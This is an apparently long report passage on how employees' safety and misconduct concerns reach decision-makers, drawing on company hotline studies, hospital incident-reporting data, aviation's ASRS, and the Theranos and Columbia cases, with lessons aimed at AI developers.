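An executive may know too little about the work to judge a technical warning and will then ask someone who does, often the manager whose decision the employee is questioning. An executive can also set a warning aside because it came through unofficial channels, as NASA managers did in 2003 with engineers' requests for photographs of the damaged shuttle Columbia. The number of messages also grows with the company. If one employee in ten writes to the chief executive about a concern each year, the chief executive of a 300-person company receives 30 messages, and the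 chief executive of a 5,300-person company receives 530. That is about two every working day, so someone else will have to read most of them.

Executives can seek out concerns themselves. *Opportunities for nurses to address employee voice in health care providers*, a review of research, describes four cases in which every hospital chief executive used "rounding", or visiting staff at work, as the main way to get their feedback. Logs of these visits helped track trends. With a log, the conversation can stay informal and the organization can still match a complaint from one ward with a similar one from another.

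### Who gets heard

Status affects who speaks up and how soon. Kemp reports that in Gallup's survey, 55% of leaders and managers who knew of unethical behavior had reported it, compared with 39% of other employees. Oelrich, by contrast, found that rank had no effect on reporting, though Gallup asked about a much broader range of behavior than the fraud and corruption Oelrich studied.

Delay can matter as much as silence. The review of research on nurses describes an experiment in which Krenz and colleagues observed 78 hospital staff, including 36 nurses and 13 senior doctors, during ten days of simulated emergencies and other team training. Hierarchy and the leader's behavior delayed when nurses first spoke but did not reduce how often they spoke overall, so a count of comments would have missed the effect. Similarly, an engineer who waits a week before contradicting a senior researcher may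 speak as often as her colleagues but raise her concern only after the release.

Newcomers may notice recurring faults that long-serving colleagues have learned to treat as normal, but they know fewer people and have no record of being right. At a company growing as fast as OpenAI did, a large share of the staff are newcomers.

Connections can matter more than official rank. The hospital interviews suggest that they help an employee find the right person and choose words that person will respond to. Two engineers with the same evidence may therefore get different results because one of them used to work with the head of safety. Unofficial rank can also matter where there is no formal hierarchy, as between surgeons and anesthesiologists, where surgeons sometimes claim authority over the operating room. In a research laboratory with a flat structure, a famous scientist may have similar authority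 over people who do not report to him.

### Small organizations

Most of the evidence so far comes from large employers or small teams inside them, and there is little direct evidence from start-ups, independent research groups and small nonprofits. ECI's survey includes people at organizations with as few as two employees, but its worldwide report does not separate them from the rest. Nobody seems to have measured what share of safety concerns in start-ups reaches the people in charge.

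The nearest thing to a comparison by firm size comes from data on fraud. Organizations discover fraud most often through tips, which accounted for 43% of the cases in ACFE's 2026 report. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. In ACFE's 2018 edition, tips uncovered 29% of frauds at small businesses and 44% at larger ones, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2018), which attributed the difference partly to a lack of hotlines. If people in small firms told one another everything, tips should have uncovered a larger share of frauds there.

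Most small firms still lack hotlines. In the 2026 report, 24% of victim organizations with fewer than 100 employees had one, against 85% of larger organizations. Nearly every other anti-fraud control was also less common at the smaller organizations. Only 25% gave employees fraud training, against 77% of larger ones, and 38% had an internal audit department, against 92%. The low share of tips could come from any of these gaps. When ACFE asked investigators for the main weakness behind each fraud, fewer than 1% named the lack of a reporting mechanism.

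Small firms may have a lower share of tips because their owners catch fraud in the books before anyone has to report it, not because communication fails. This explanation fits poorly with the 2026 figures, since only 41% of the small organizations had regular management review, compared with 79% of the larger ones. However, the data include only frauds that somebody eventually detected and a professional investigated, so they would probably omit a case in which a worried bookkeeper told the owner of a small firm, who dealt with it that afternoon.

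The median loss was $126,000 at organizations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more, so the smaller firms usually lost a far larger share of their revenue. This is evidence against the assumption that being small is enough to make problems known. However, many of the smaller firms have little in common with a research laboratory, and the comparison doesn't directly measure hazards.

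### Theranos

Employees at Theranos, a young Silicon Valley blood-testing company with a strong sense of mission, raised a safety problem informally, and the case is well documented. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and claimed its device could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined in 2013, soon after finishing university. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the board.

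Cheung worked in the laboratory that tested patients' samples. Before testing patients, technicians check a device on samples whose correct values they know. She saw Theranos's device fail these checks repeatedly, and saw colleagues discard inconvenient readings as outliers. Shultz, who had worked on evaluating the device, also came to doubt its accuracy. After they compared notes, each had an ally and knew more about the device's problems.

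Both then took their concerns up the hierarchy. Cheung spoke to supervisors and eventually to Sunny Balwani, the company's president, who by her account questioned whether she was qualified to judge. Shultz spoke to Holmes, who sent him to other staff, but their explanations did not satisfy him. In April 2014 he emailed her a detailed account of his concerns. Holmes passed it to Balwani, who replied by attacking Shultz's grasp of statistics and laboratory science. Shultz resigned, and Cheung left at about the same time.

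They also took their concerns to George Shultz, an informal route that hardly any junior employee has. He listened to his grandson but continued to believe Holmes.

The informal routes were fast. Within months of joining, two of the most junior people in the company had reported a serious technical problem to its chief executive, its president and a director. They noticed the problem, spoke up, and reached people who could stop the testing. The concern failed at the last of the four stages because Holmes and Balwani did not want to act and George Shultz had no independent way to judge a dispute about laboratory results. Shultz was a second recipient, but he trusted Holmes and relied heavily on her judgment.

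Their reports to outsiders had more effect. Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in 2015, and she and Shultz became sources for the *Wall Street Journal*. Inspectors arrived about a year and a half after the two resigned, and found problems that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided two years of results from its device. It closed in 2018, and in 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud.

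A formal channel that ended with Balwani would have produced the same answer. One that required a director to record the complaint and ask an outside laboratory to repeat the tests might have stopped the testing much sooner, but only if the directors wanted to know the result. Theranos is an extreme case because the people at the top were deceiving investors. In ACFE's broader data, frauds by owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the figure for employees, and owners' frauds took the longest to detect. Most executives who reject a safety warning are not committing fraud, but they may be just as sure that the junior employee is mistaken.

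### When informal routes are enough

Informal contact is likely to be enough when a hazard embarrasses nobody and the person who notices it can explain it directly to someone able to fix it. This may describe most problems in a 20-person research group. The leader knows the work well enough to follow an incomplete explanation, and the engineer can ask a week later what happened. Expecting that question puts some of the same pressure on the leader to respond as a formal duty would.

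Raising a concern informally with a trusted leader is much less likely to be enough when the concern is about that leader, or when acting on it would require a large sacrifice from them. Disagreements over a release often require such a sacrifice, because the executive who hears the objection has already made the decision. The employee then needs a second person who has authority and independent judgment. A small company may have no such person, so strong trust between the employee and the leader doesn't solve the problem.

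Growth weakens informal routes even if the culture stays the same. Suppose every manager oversees eight people. In a company of 300, most employees have two managers between them and the chief executive, and in a company of 5,300 most have three. If each manager has an 80% chance of passing a concern on intact, the chance that it reaches the chief executive falls from 64% (0.8²) to 51% (0.8³), a modest loss given that the company is almost 18 times larger.

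Losing direct contact with executives does more damage than adding layers of management. Suppose that in the smaller company the employee also has a 50% chance of raising the concern with the chief executive directly, perhaps over lunch. If this is independent of whether her managers pass the concern on, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.36 × 0.5, or 82%. In the larger company her chance of direct contact might be 2%, and the total would be about 52%. Most of that fall comes from the loss of informal contact, which was never part of a procedure that the company could have chosen to keep.

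As a company grows, its leaders may not notice that a smaller share of concerns reaches them informally, because nobody records the ones that don't. A chief executive who heard two concerns a month when the company had 300 people, and still hears two a month at 5,300, could easily conclude that people speak as freely as before.

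## Company hotlines and what their records show

Employees use company hotlines to report suspected misconduct by telephone or web form, usually with the option of staying anonymous. The company opens a case for each report, which creates a record that a conversation with a manager does not. Many US companies set up hotlines under legal pressure. In 1991, federal sentencing guidelines began to allow lighter sentences for convicted companies that had an effective compliance program, including a reporting system. In 1994, only 51% of the 1,000 largest US companies had any kind of reporting line, according to a study cited in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018). After several financial scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required publicly traded companies to accept anonymous reports from employees about "questionable accounting or auditing matters".

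### From intake to feedback

Outside vendors answered more than 90% of the 214 telephone hotlines that Eugene Soltes, of Harvard Business School, examined. The operator writes down what the caller says. In trial calls, the written version depended so much on the operator's skill that Soltes used only web forms and email for his main study. One line also cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. An operator used to complaints about theft and harassment would probably struggle more with an account of a faulty test for dangerous AI abilities, while a web form would keep the reporter's own words.

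The company or its vendor then triages each report, deciding who will review it and how urgently. At some companies, every report goes to the chief compliance officer or the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. Others let the vendor sort reports by subject, so that accounting concerns go to internal audit and harassment goes to human resources. A report filed under the wrong subject reaches someone who can't judge it. When Soltes asked about an instruction to hold back invoices, which can be a way of falsifying accounts, two companies told him to talk to local human resources staff.

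Companies can also lose track of reports that pass between departments. NAVEX sells hotlines and the software that companies use to track cases. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a case marked closed within a day has often gone to another department, which is still investigating it. The people who oversee the hotline then see a closed case and stop following it.

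A company's own staff normally investigate hotline reports. At ADT, a home security company, the hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, but before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately, according to its forensic audit manager. Callers had reported one theft scheme more than seven times over two years. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought that investigating the first call properly might have limited the loss to $7,000.

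Investigators can post questions for an anonymous reporter, who can read them by logging back in with a PIN. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, reporters returned to only 31% of anonymous reports in 2025. An investigator who needs one more detail may therefore have to close the case for lack of information.

The investigator decides whether the report is substantiated, meaning at least partly correct, and managers decide what to do about it. Managers may not act even when the hotline works. Officers at the bank Wells Fargo took no action after numerous hotline reports that staff were fraudulently creating customer accounts.

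Companies typically don't tell people who file reports what the outcome was, because they worry about privacy and lawsuits. To the person who filed it, a report that led to a dismissal may look the same as one that nobody read, which gives her and her colleagues little reason to think another report would be worthwhile. Hazards require less secrecy, because a company can tell an engineer that it has rerun her test without revealing anyone's disciplinary record.

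### Testing hotlines by using them

Outsiders rarely see what happens to a real report, so Soltes used fictional ones. He drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized US firms and wrote four questions, about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Each asked the company for advice, so that he could tell whether anyone had read it. He sent the questions in 2017 and published the final results as *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020). The detailed counts below come from his 2018 draft.

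Of the 231 companies whose hotlines he could test, 49 had at least one obstacle to reporting. He counted 53 obstacles, 43 of them on the web. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to the vendor's general page instead of the company's own form. Another 13 websites were incomplete or didn't work. Four email addresses bounced and two phone lines were dead. One company's email address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from employees' work accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offered to take an anonymous report.

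Companies answered most of the questions that got through. Soltes sent 638 questions, and companies closed or ignored 64 of them (10%) within two weeks. The first reply took 4.7 days on average. He concluded that the common complaint about companies setting up hotlines only for show is overstated. He suspects that many hotlines worked well at first and then deteriorated because nobody maintained them. A company could find most of these faults by calling its own hotline every few months.

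Soltes sent nothing after his first message, so a quick reply doesn't prove that a good investigation followed. He also left out smaller companies, which are less likely to have full-time compliance staff, and he thought this probably made hotlines look better than they are. The faults may have changed since 2017, but a new hotline at a fast-growing company could deteriorate in the same way.

### Reports and lawsuits

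A hotline that works may still make no difference to the company. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Stubben and Welch (2018) looked for such a difference using more than 1.2 million internal reports from over 900 US public companies. NAVEX supplied the records without names or the text of the reports. The study appeared in final form in 2020, but the figures here are from the 2018 version.

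The two accounting researchers measured each company's use of its hotline by how many reports employees filed, how much information each report contained, and how often managers opened and reviewed the reports. They then compared use with later lawsuits. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than 84% of the others do.

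| Stubben and Welch's outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), published on CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that if companies received more internal reports simply because they had worse problems, they should also face more lawsuits. The researchers found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits and did not have more reports made to regulators. This is fairly good evidence against treating a high count of internal reports as the mark of a bad company.

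It is much weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were older and more profitable. Companies with entrenched managers, fast growth or signs of manipulated earnings used them less, and Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* adds weak internal controls to the list. Good management could therefore produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies receive 3 reports per 100 employees and face 5 lawsuits each, while badly run ones receive 1 report per 100 and face 10 lawsuits. The companies with more reports would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but they can hardly adjust for managers' honesty. How often managers review reports also partly reflects how attentive they are in general.

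A stronger test would randomize hotline use, perhaps by advertising the hotline in randomly chosen offices and comparing later problems there with those in other offices. Such evidence is scarce. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) notes that these systems are difficult to study in the field and instead tests them in a laboratory experiment with mild punishment for misconduct. It also raises the possibility that a hotline could make a company with widespread misconduct look compliant.

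Lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety, because a hazard can exist for years before it injures someone who might sue. The finding about fast growth may be the most useful part of the study for AI developers. Whatever its cause, it suggests that their employees may use a hotline less than employees of slower-growing companies do.

### Current benchmarks

NAVEX is by far the largest source of data on internal reports. Its newest figures cover 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organizations with about 77 million employees. The figures come from its own customers, and NAVEX has a commercial interest in presenting heavy hotline use as healthy. It advises organizations to log every report in one central system, and it sells such a system.

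| Measure in NAVEX's 2025 data | Median organization |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Reports per 100 employees, where the organization logs only web and telephone reports | 1.06 |
| Reports per 100 employees, where it logs every source | 2.36 |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% |
| Share of investigated allegations substantiated | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |

The median rate of 1.65 is a record, and the time to close a case rose to 28 days from 21 the year before. If an engineer reported a concern about a release three weeks away, a case that took 28 days would still be open when the release happened. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, reports a nearly identical share of anonymous reports, 56%. The 44% substantiation rate excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information, so they confirmed less than 44% of all reports.

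The tenth of organizations with the lowest rates received 0.3 or fewer reports per 100 employees, and the tenth with the highest rates received 13.6 or more. Organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees had a median of 3.27, while no larger size group had a median above 1.4 in any year from 2022 to 2025. NAVEX counts only organizations that received at least ten reports in the year, so a company of 300 people needs a rate of 3.3 per 100 to be included. Leaving out small companies with few reports could alone explain much of the gap, so the higher median doesn't establish that people in smaller organizations speak more freely.

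Smaller organizations also had the highest substantiation rate, at 50%, but they took no action on 36% of their substantiated reports, compared with 14% across all organizations. Some of those reports may have needed no action, or someone may have fixed the problem before the case closed. Still, the difference is some reason to doubt that a small organization will act once it knows a report is true.

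Many organizations also log concerns that people raise informally, whether in person, by email or with a manager. Investigators at the median organization substantiated 60% of these concerns, compared with 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports. Nearly all the people who raised them gave their names, which makes it easier to ask follow-up questions. Managers may also log only the concerns that already look solid. Even so, an organization that records only hotline reports omits the kind most often substantiated.

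### What a silent year means

At the median rate, a company of 100 people would average 1.65 reports a year and a company of 3,000 would average 49.5. If reports arrive independently, the smaller company has about a 19% chance (e^(−1.65)) of a year with none. For the larger company, the chance is practically zero (e^(−49.5)).

About one in five companies of 100 people would therefore receive no reports in a given year by chance, even if their employees were as willing to report as people elsewhere. The real share is probably higher, because NAVEX excludes the organizations with the fewest reports. At a rate of 0.3 reports per 100 people, a company of 100 would have a 74% chance of receiving none in a year. A company of 3,000 would still average nine reports a year and would have about one chance in 8,000 of receiving none.

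If a large company's hotline gets no reports in a year, employees almost certainly don't know about it, don't trust it or can't get through. At a small company, a year without reports could have the same causes, or there may be no problem with the hotline. Most companies that small don't have one.

Reports about product hazards are much rarer. Only 0.69% of the reports in NAVEX's data concerned product quality and safety. At that share of the median rate, the company of 100 would receive one such report about every 88 years, and the company of 3,000 would receive one about every three years. This is a rough calculation, and an AI developer's reports would surely differ from those of the retailers and hospitals that are common in the data. But a board that looks only at the yearly total will learn very little about whether employees are raising hazards.

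Many executives misread the number of hotline reports. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that their leadership teams had set a goal of zero reports, which a company can reach by never telling employees about the hotline. Other executives accepted some reports but thought that an above-average number for their industry meant the company had problems.

The subjects of reports can be more informative than their number. In NAVEX's data, the organizations with the fewest reports per employee received an unusually large share about accounting and a small share about conduct at work, possibly because their employees think the hotline is only for financial matters. Hotline records alone can't show what share of problems employees report, but a company can estimate it by comparing those records with problems it finds in other ways. If an audit finds 20 faults and employees had reported 5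 of them, that suggests employees report about 25% of faults of that kind.

### What hotlines are built to catch

Hotlines work best when someone has broken a rule and an investigator can establish the facts. In NAVEX's data, 48% of reports concern conduct at work, such as harassment, discrimination and incivility. Another 35% concern business integrity, which includes bribery, conflicts of interest and data protection. NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types, but none is for a decision that an employee considers too dangerous. The closest fit is product quality and safety, or else the catch-all category "Other".

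The legal requirement is also narrow. Sarbanes-Oxley requires an AI developer that sells shares to the public to accept anonymous reports about its accounting, but not about its models.

Hotlines are especially poorly suited to disagreements over a release. A typical web form has fields for where and when the incident took place, who knew about it and how many times it happened. An engineer who thinks the safety margin is too thin has no incident to describe, and whoever handles triage has no obvious place to send her report.

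Compliance staff can differ sharply even on questions within their own field. In Soltes's bribery question, a city council member who might later vote on zoning decisions affecting the company wanted to use its parking lot for his child's school. Most companies asked for more details, but 46 gave a definite answer. Of these, 52% said the company could go ahead and 47% said it should not, though all had the same facts. Whether a model is safe to release is a harder question and outside their field, so there is little reason to expect compliance staff to answer it reliably.

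Companies may also be less willing to act on such complaints. Compliance Week suggested in October 2025 that they act more readily on complaints that blame one person and have limited consequences. A warning about a release usually concerns a decision for which several executives share responsibility, and acting on it could delay the company's main product.

### When the manager is the problem

A hotline can still help with safety. It gives an employee a way around a manager who is hiding a problem, even if she knows nobody senior. It can also work when the problem is the chief executive. In 2025 an anonymous tip to the hotline of Nestlé, the food company, alleged that its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, was in a relationship with a marketing executive who reported directly to him. An independent law firm investigated and confirmed the relationship, which broke company policy, and Nestlé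 announced Freixe's departure on September 1, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025).

The Nestlé case was almost ideal for a hotline because it involved one accused person, a clear rule and a fact that outsiders could check. Some safety concerns are similar. If a manager orders an engineer to leave a known fault out of a safety report, an investigator can compare the test records with the report and ask who edited it. The investigator needs some technical help but doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is. Once the investigator shows that the manager hid the fault, people with authority over the release can reconsider it with the correct results.

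Whether the hotline bypasses the manager depends on who receives the report. A vendor can take a complaint about the chief executive, but the complaint hardly bypasses him if the vendor's only contact at the company is a general counsel who reports to him. Nestlé's case went to an outside law firm. A company can arrange a more independent route in advance by having the vendor send any report that names a senior executive straight to an independent director. That would be harder in a company of 100 people, where there may be no independent director and colleagues may easily guess who wrote an anonymous report.

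## Hazard reports and dissent procedures in safety-critical work

Company hotlines work best for reporting broken rules. Hospitals and airlines have separate procedures for reporting hazards, and NASA and the US nuclear regulator have procedures for employees who disagree with a decision. Hospitals provide the best evidence on how much such procedures miss, because a patient's medical record often shows that something went wrong even if nobody reported it.

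### Hospital incident reports

In most hospitals, any employee can file an incident report when care harms a patient or nearly does. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services examined how much of the harm these reports capture. Physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. They identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, and hospitals later answered questions about 293 of them. Staff had reported only 40 of those 293 events, or 14%.

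Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than temporary harm. They reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding after treatment with blood-thinning drugs.

Hospital administrators rarely cited fear or futility to explain why staff had not reported events. They thought that staff had not recognized 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of types that staff usually did report, and administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would do it. But the administrators were guessing at other people's reasons, and frightened employees may not have confided in them. HHS OIG also found that hospitals expected staff to report any harm, yet none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators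 it interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report.

Attention to specific events seems to increase reporting of them. Falls are a common focus of hospital safety work, and staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 harms from catheters. Some administrators worried that uneven reporting draws resources toward sudden, visible events such as falls and away from harm that develops slowly, such as blood clots.

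Few reports led to lasting changes. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after 5.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harmful events, or 35%, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reported that hospitals had missed 49%, and that it was unclear whether they had captured the remaining 16%. HHS OIG reads this as a sign of improvement, but the newer figure doesn't show that staff became more willing to report, because it counts events that hospitals found by any kind of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events. Staff still did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, often because their hospitals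 defined harm narrowly.

Capture rates in Europe have been lower still. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, looked for reports matching 498 harmful events that reviewers had found in the 2004 records of 14 Dutch hospitals. Staff had reported 10 of them, or 2%. Including patients' complaints and legal claims raised the number to 18. Staff at those hospitals filed at least 5,592 incident reports that year, so a heavily used reporting system can still miss nearly all of the harm that a careful record review finds.

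Reviewers found the unreported harm in the medical records, so somebody had usually noticed the patient's condition and treated it, and colleagues may well have discussed it on the ward. The low reporting rates therefore don't mean that staff were hiding the harm. The studies show that a manager who relies on incident reports sees a small and unrepresentative share of it. None of them measured how much harm managers learned about through conversation, so they can't show whether formal or informal routes capture more.

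### Estimating what nobody recorded

Reviewers miss events too, so their list is not a complete count. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates the total from two incomplete lists. Suppose a review of a company's safety tests finds 40 events, staff report 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Staff reported 4 of the reviewers' 40, or 10%. If they also reported 10% of the events that the reviewers missed, their 10 reports are a tenth of the total:

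total = 40 × 10 / 4 = 100

The capture rate is 10%. The two lists together contain 46 different events (40 + 10 − 4), so about 54 of the estimated 100 are on neither. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries* used the same formula to estimate deaths in villages where two networks of local informants had each listed the cases they knew of.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that staff are equally likely to report events the reviewers find and events they miss. This assumption fails when some events are so conspicuous that both groups notice them, or when reviewers read the incident reports before they start looking. Suppose the true total is still 100, but the overlap is 8 because both groups found the obvious events. The formula then gives a total of 50 and a capture rate of 20%, which is too high. The error can also go the other way.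 If staff don't report faults that they expect the reviewers to find, the overlap might be only 2, and the formula would give a total of 200 and a capture rate of 5%.

Researchers can't tell from two lists alone which error has occurred. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, strongly recommends using at least three sources. Even then, the total must not change during the count, each event should have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the researchers must match the lists correctly. If an engineer and a reviewer describe the same fault so differently that nobody matches their reports, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too large.

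A study of one large English hospital shows how much unequal chances can matter. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared two lists of incidents, many of them harmless, from 1,006 admissions. Reviewers found 303 and staff reported 54, with 33 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 496 and a capture rate of 11%. But reviewers found all 136 of the known harmful incidents, while staff reported only 6 of those. It is better to calculate the two kinds separately:

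| Incidents in Sari and colleagues' study | Reviewers found | Staff reported | On both lists | Estimated total | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 136 | 6 | 6 | 136 | 4% |
| Harmless | 167 | 48 | 27 | 297 | 16% |
| Sum of the two | 303 | 54 | 33 | 433 | 12% |

The single calculation overestimated the total by about 60 incidents because reviewers easily found the harmful incidents but staff were unlikely to report them. Separate calculations for harmful and harmless incidents also show that staff reported the harmless ones about four times as often.

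Small numbers also make the estimate uncertain. If staff report 10% of events and reviewers find 40, the expected overlap is 4, but chance alone could easily make it anything from 1 to 8, which would put the estimated capture rate anywhere from 2.5% to 20%. A small company can learn from such a check that staff fail to report most faults, but it can't tell whether the rate improved from one year to the next.

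### Aviation's outside recipient

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created after a warning failed to reach the pilots who needed it. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. Linda Connell, a former ASRS director, gave a slightly different account in *Secret is safe*, an article for the pilots' association AOPA, saying that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had heard from United and "didn't know what to do with the information".

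The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and had received no reports after six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, and the pilots' union told the agency that it could not be the one to receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA, which had experts on human error in aviation and no power to punish pilots, took over collecting them.

Anyone who works in aviation can send NASA a report online or by mail. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter for details. NASA removes all names, sends the identifying part of the form back to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA has agreed not to ask for reporters' identities, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that confidentiality has never failed under NASA's management.

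Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule by accident
- the case involves no crime or accident and doesn't show that she is unfit to fly
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the past five years
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it

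Immunity can't be the only attraction, because about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to AOPA.

NASA has no authority to fix hazards, so it alerts those who do. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA also publishes extracts from reports in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter with more than 33,000 email subscribers. Pilots can therefore see that someone reads the reports, while most callers to a company hotline never find out whether anyone read theirs.

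NASA received more than two million reports between 1976 and the end of 2023, including 106,087 in 2023. Over the whole period it sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

Removing names works well partly because of this volume. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so an account of a confusing clearance could have come from any of them. If only four people at a company run a particular test, a report of a fault in that test nearly identifies its author, even with the name removed. Spotting trends also requires many similar events. NASA publishes sets of 50 related reports on subjects such as checklist errors, whereas a company that receives six reports a year about six different tests has nothing to compare. But one report is enough for an alert, and an outside recipient and limited immunity don't require many events either. A company can also give feedback on a small scale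 by telling the reporter what it did.

### When the data reveal a danger and nobody acts

Aviation also shows how a reporting system can fail despite holding many reports. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along a set path called Route 4, and the jet had just turned toward its runway, according to congressional testimony by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents (NTSB 2026).

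The FAA had records of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). Investigators told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time, checking whether anyone had broken a rule. "The pattern was missed," one investigator said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. She added that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because reports made the facility look bad.

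Local controllers had nevertheless seen the danger. After a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, they formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing Route 4. The FAA did neither until after the collision, when it closed part of the route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The controllers had already identified the problem and proposed a solution, so better data collection would not have helped much. They had no procedure that could force someone with authority over the route to answer them.

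### Columbia

NASA's engineers faced a similar problem in January 2003. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but it was too blurry to show whether the wing was damaged. A group called the Debris Assessment Team began to study the strike. The Defense Department had telescopes and satellites that might have photographed the wing in orbit.

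The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three requests for such pictures. The head of the group that analyzed launch film asked a shuttle manager in person on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager called another shuttle manager, and Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, emailed a manager in the engineering department.

The first two requests for pictures led shuttle managers to contact the Defense Department, which began to look into taking them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about these contacts and asked managers who had a formal "requirement" for pictures. They knew of none. Nobody asked the Debris Assessment Team, whose own request had gone up through the engineering department and stopped there. On the seventh day of the mission, NASA withdrew its inquiry to the Defense Department.

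Rocha then wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Detert and Edmondson found that employees in general share this unspoken rule against going over the boss's head.

The team continued its analysis without pictures, using a computer model that engineers had tested only on much smaller pieces of debris. It concluded, with considerable uncertainty, that the shuttle could return safely. The summary given to the mission's managers left out most of that uncertainty. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven. In a later study requested by the investigators, NASA concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

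The engineers noticed the problem and raised it three times, through both conversation and the official hierarchy. The concern failed to surface because each manager heard only part of it. Managers also expected the engineers to show that the wing was damaged before asking for the pictures that would have shown whether it was. Ham's decision ended all three requests, although they had appeared to go through independent routes.

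### A right to an answer

After the accident, NASA gave its engineers and safety officials a line of authority separate from that of the managers responsible for schedule and budget. It also wrote down a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can agree to support it anyway or register a dissent. If they dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and the points they dispute, then take the question to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. Writing the document together makes it harder for a manager to soften the concern on its way up.

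NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery at its flight review in June 2006 because foam might come off one part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if the shuttle were damaged, the crew could wait at the International Space Station for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections and chose not to appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

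That disagreement surfaced completely, and the decision-maker explained why he was going ahead. The safe return doesn't prove that he was right, since a flight with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster would still return safely 99 times out of 100. The case is also weak evidence of how junior engineers fare, because Scolese and O'Connor already had a say in the decision, unlike Rocha in 2003.

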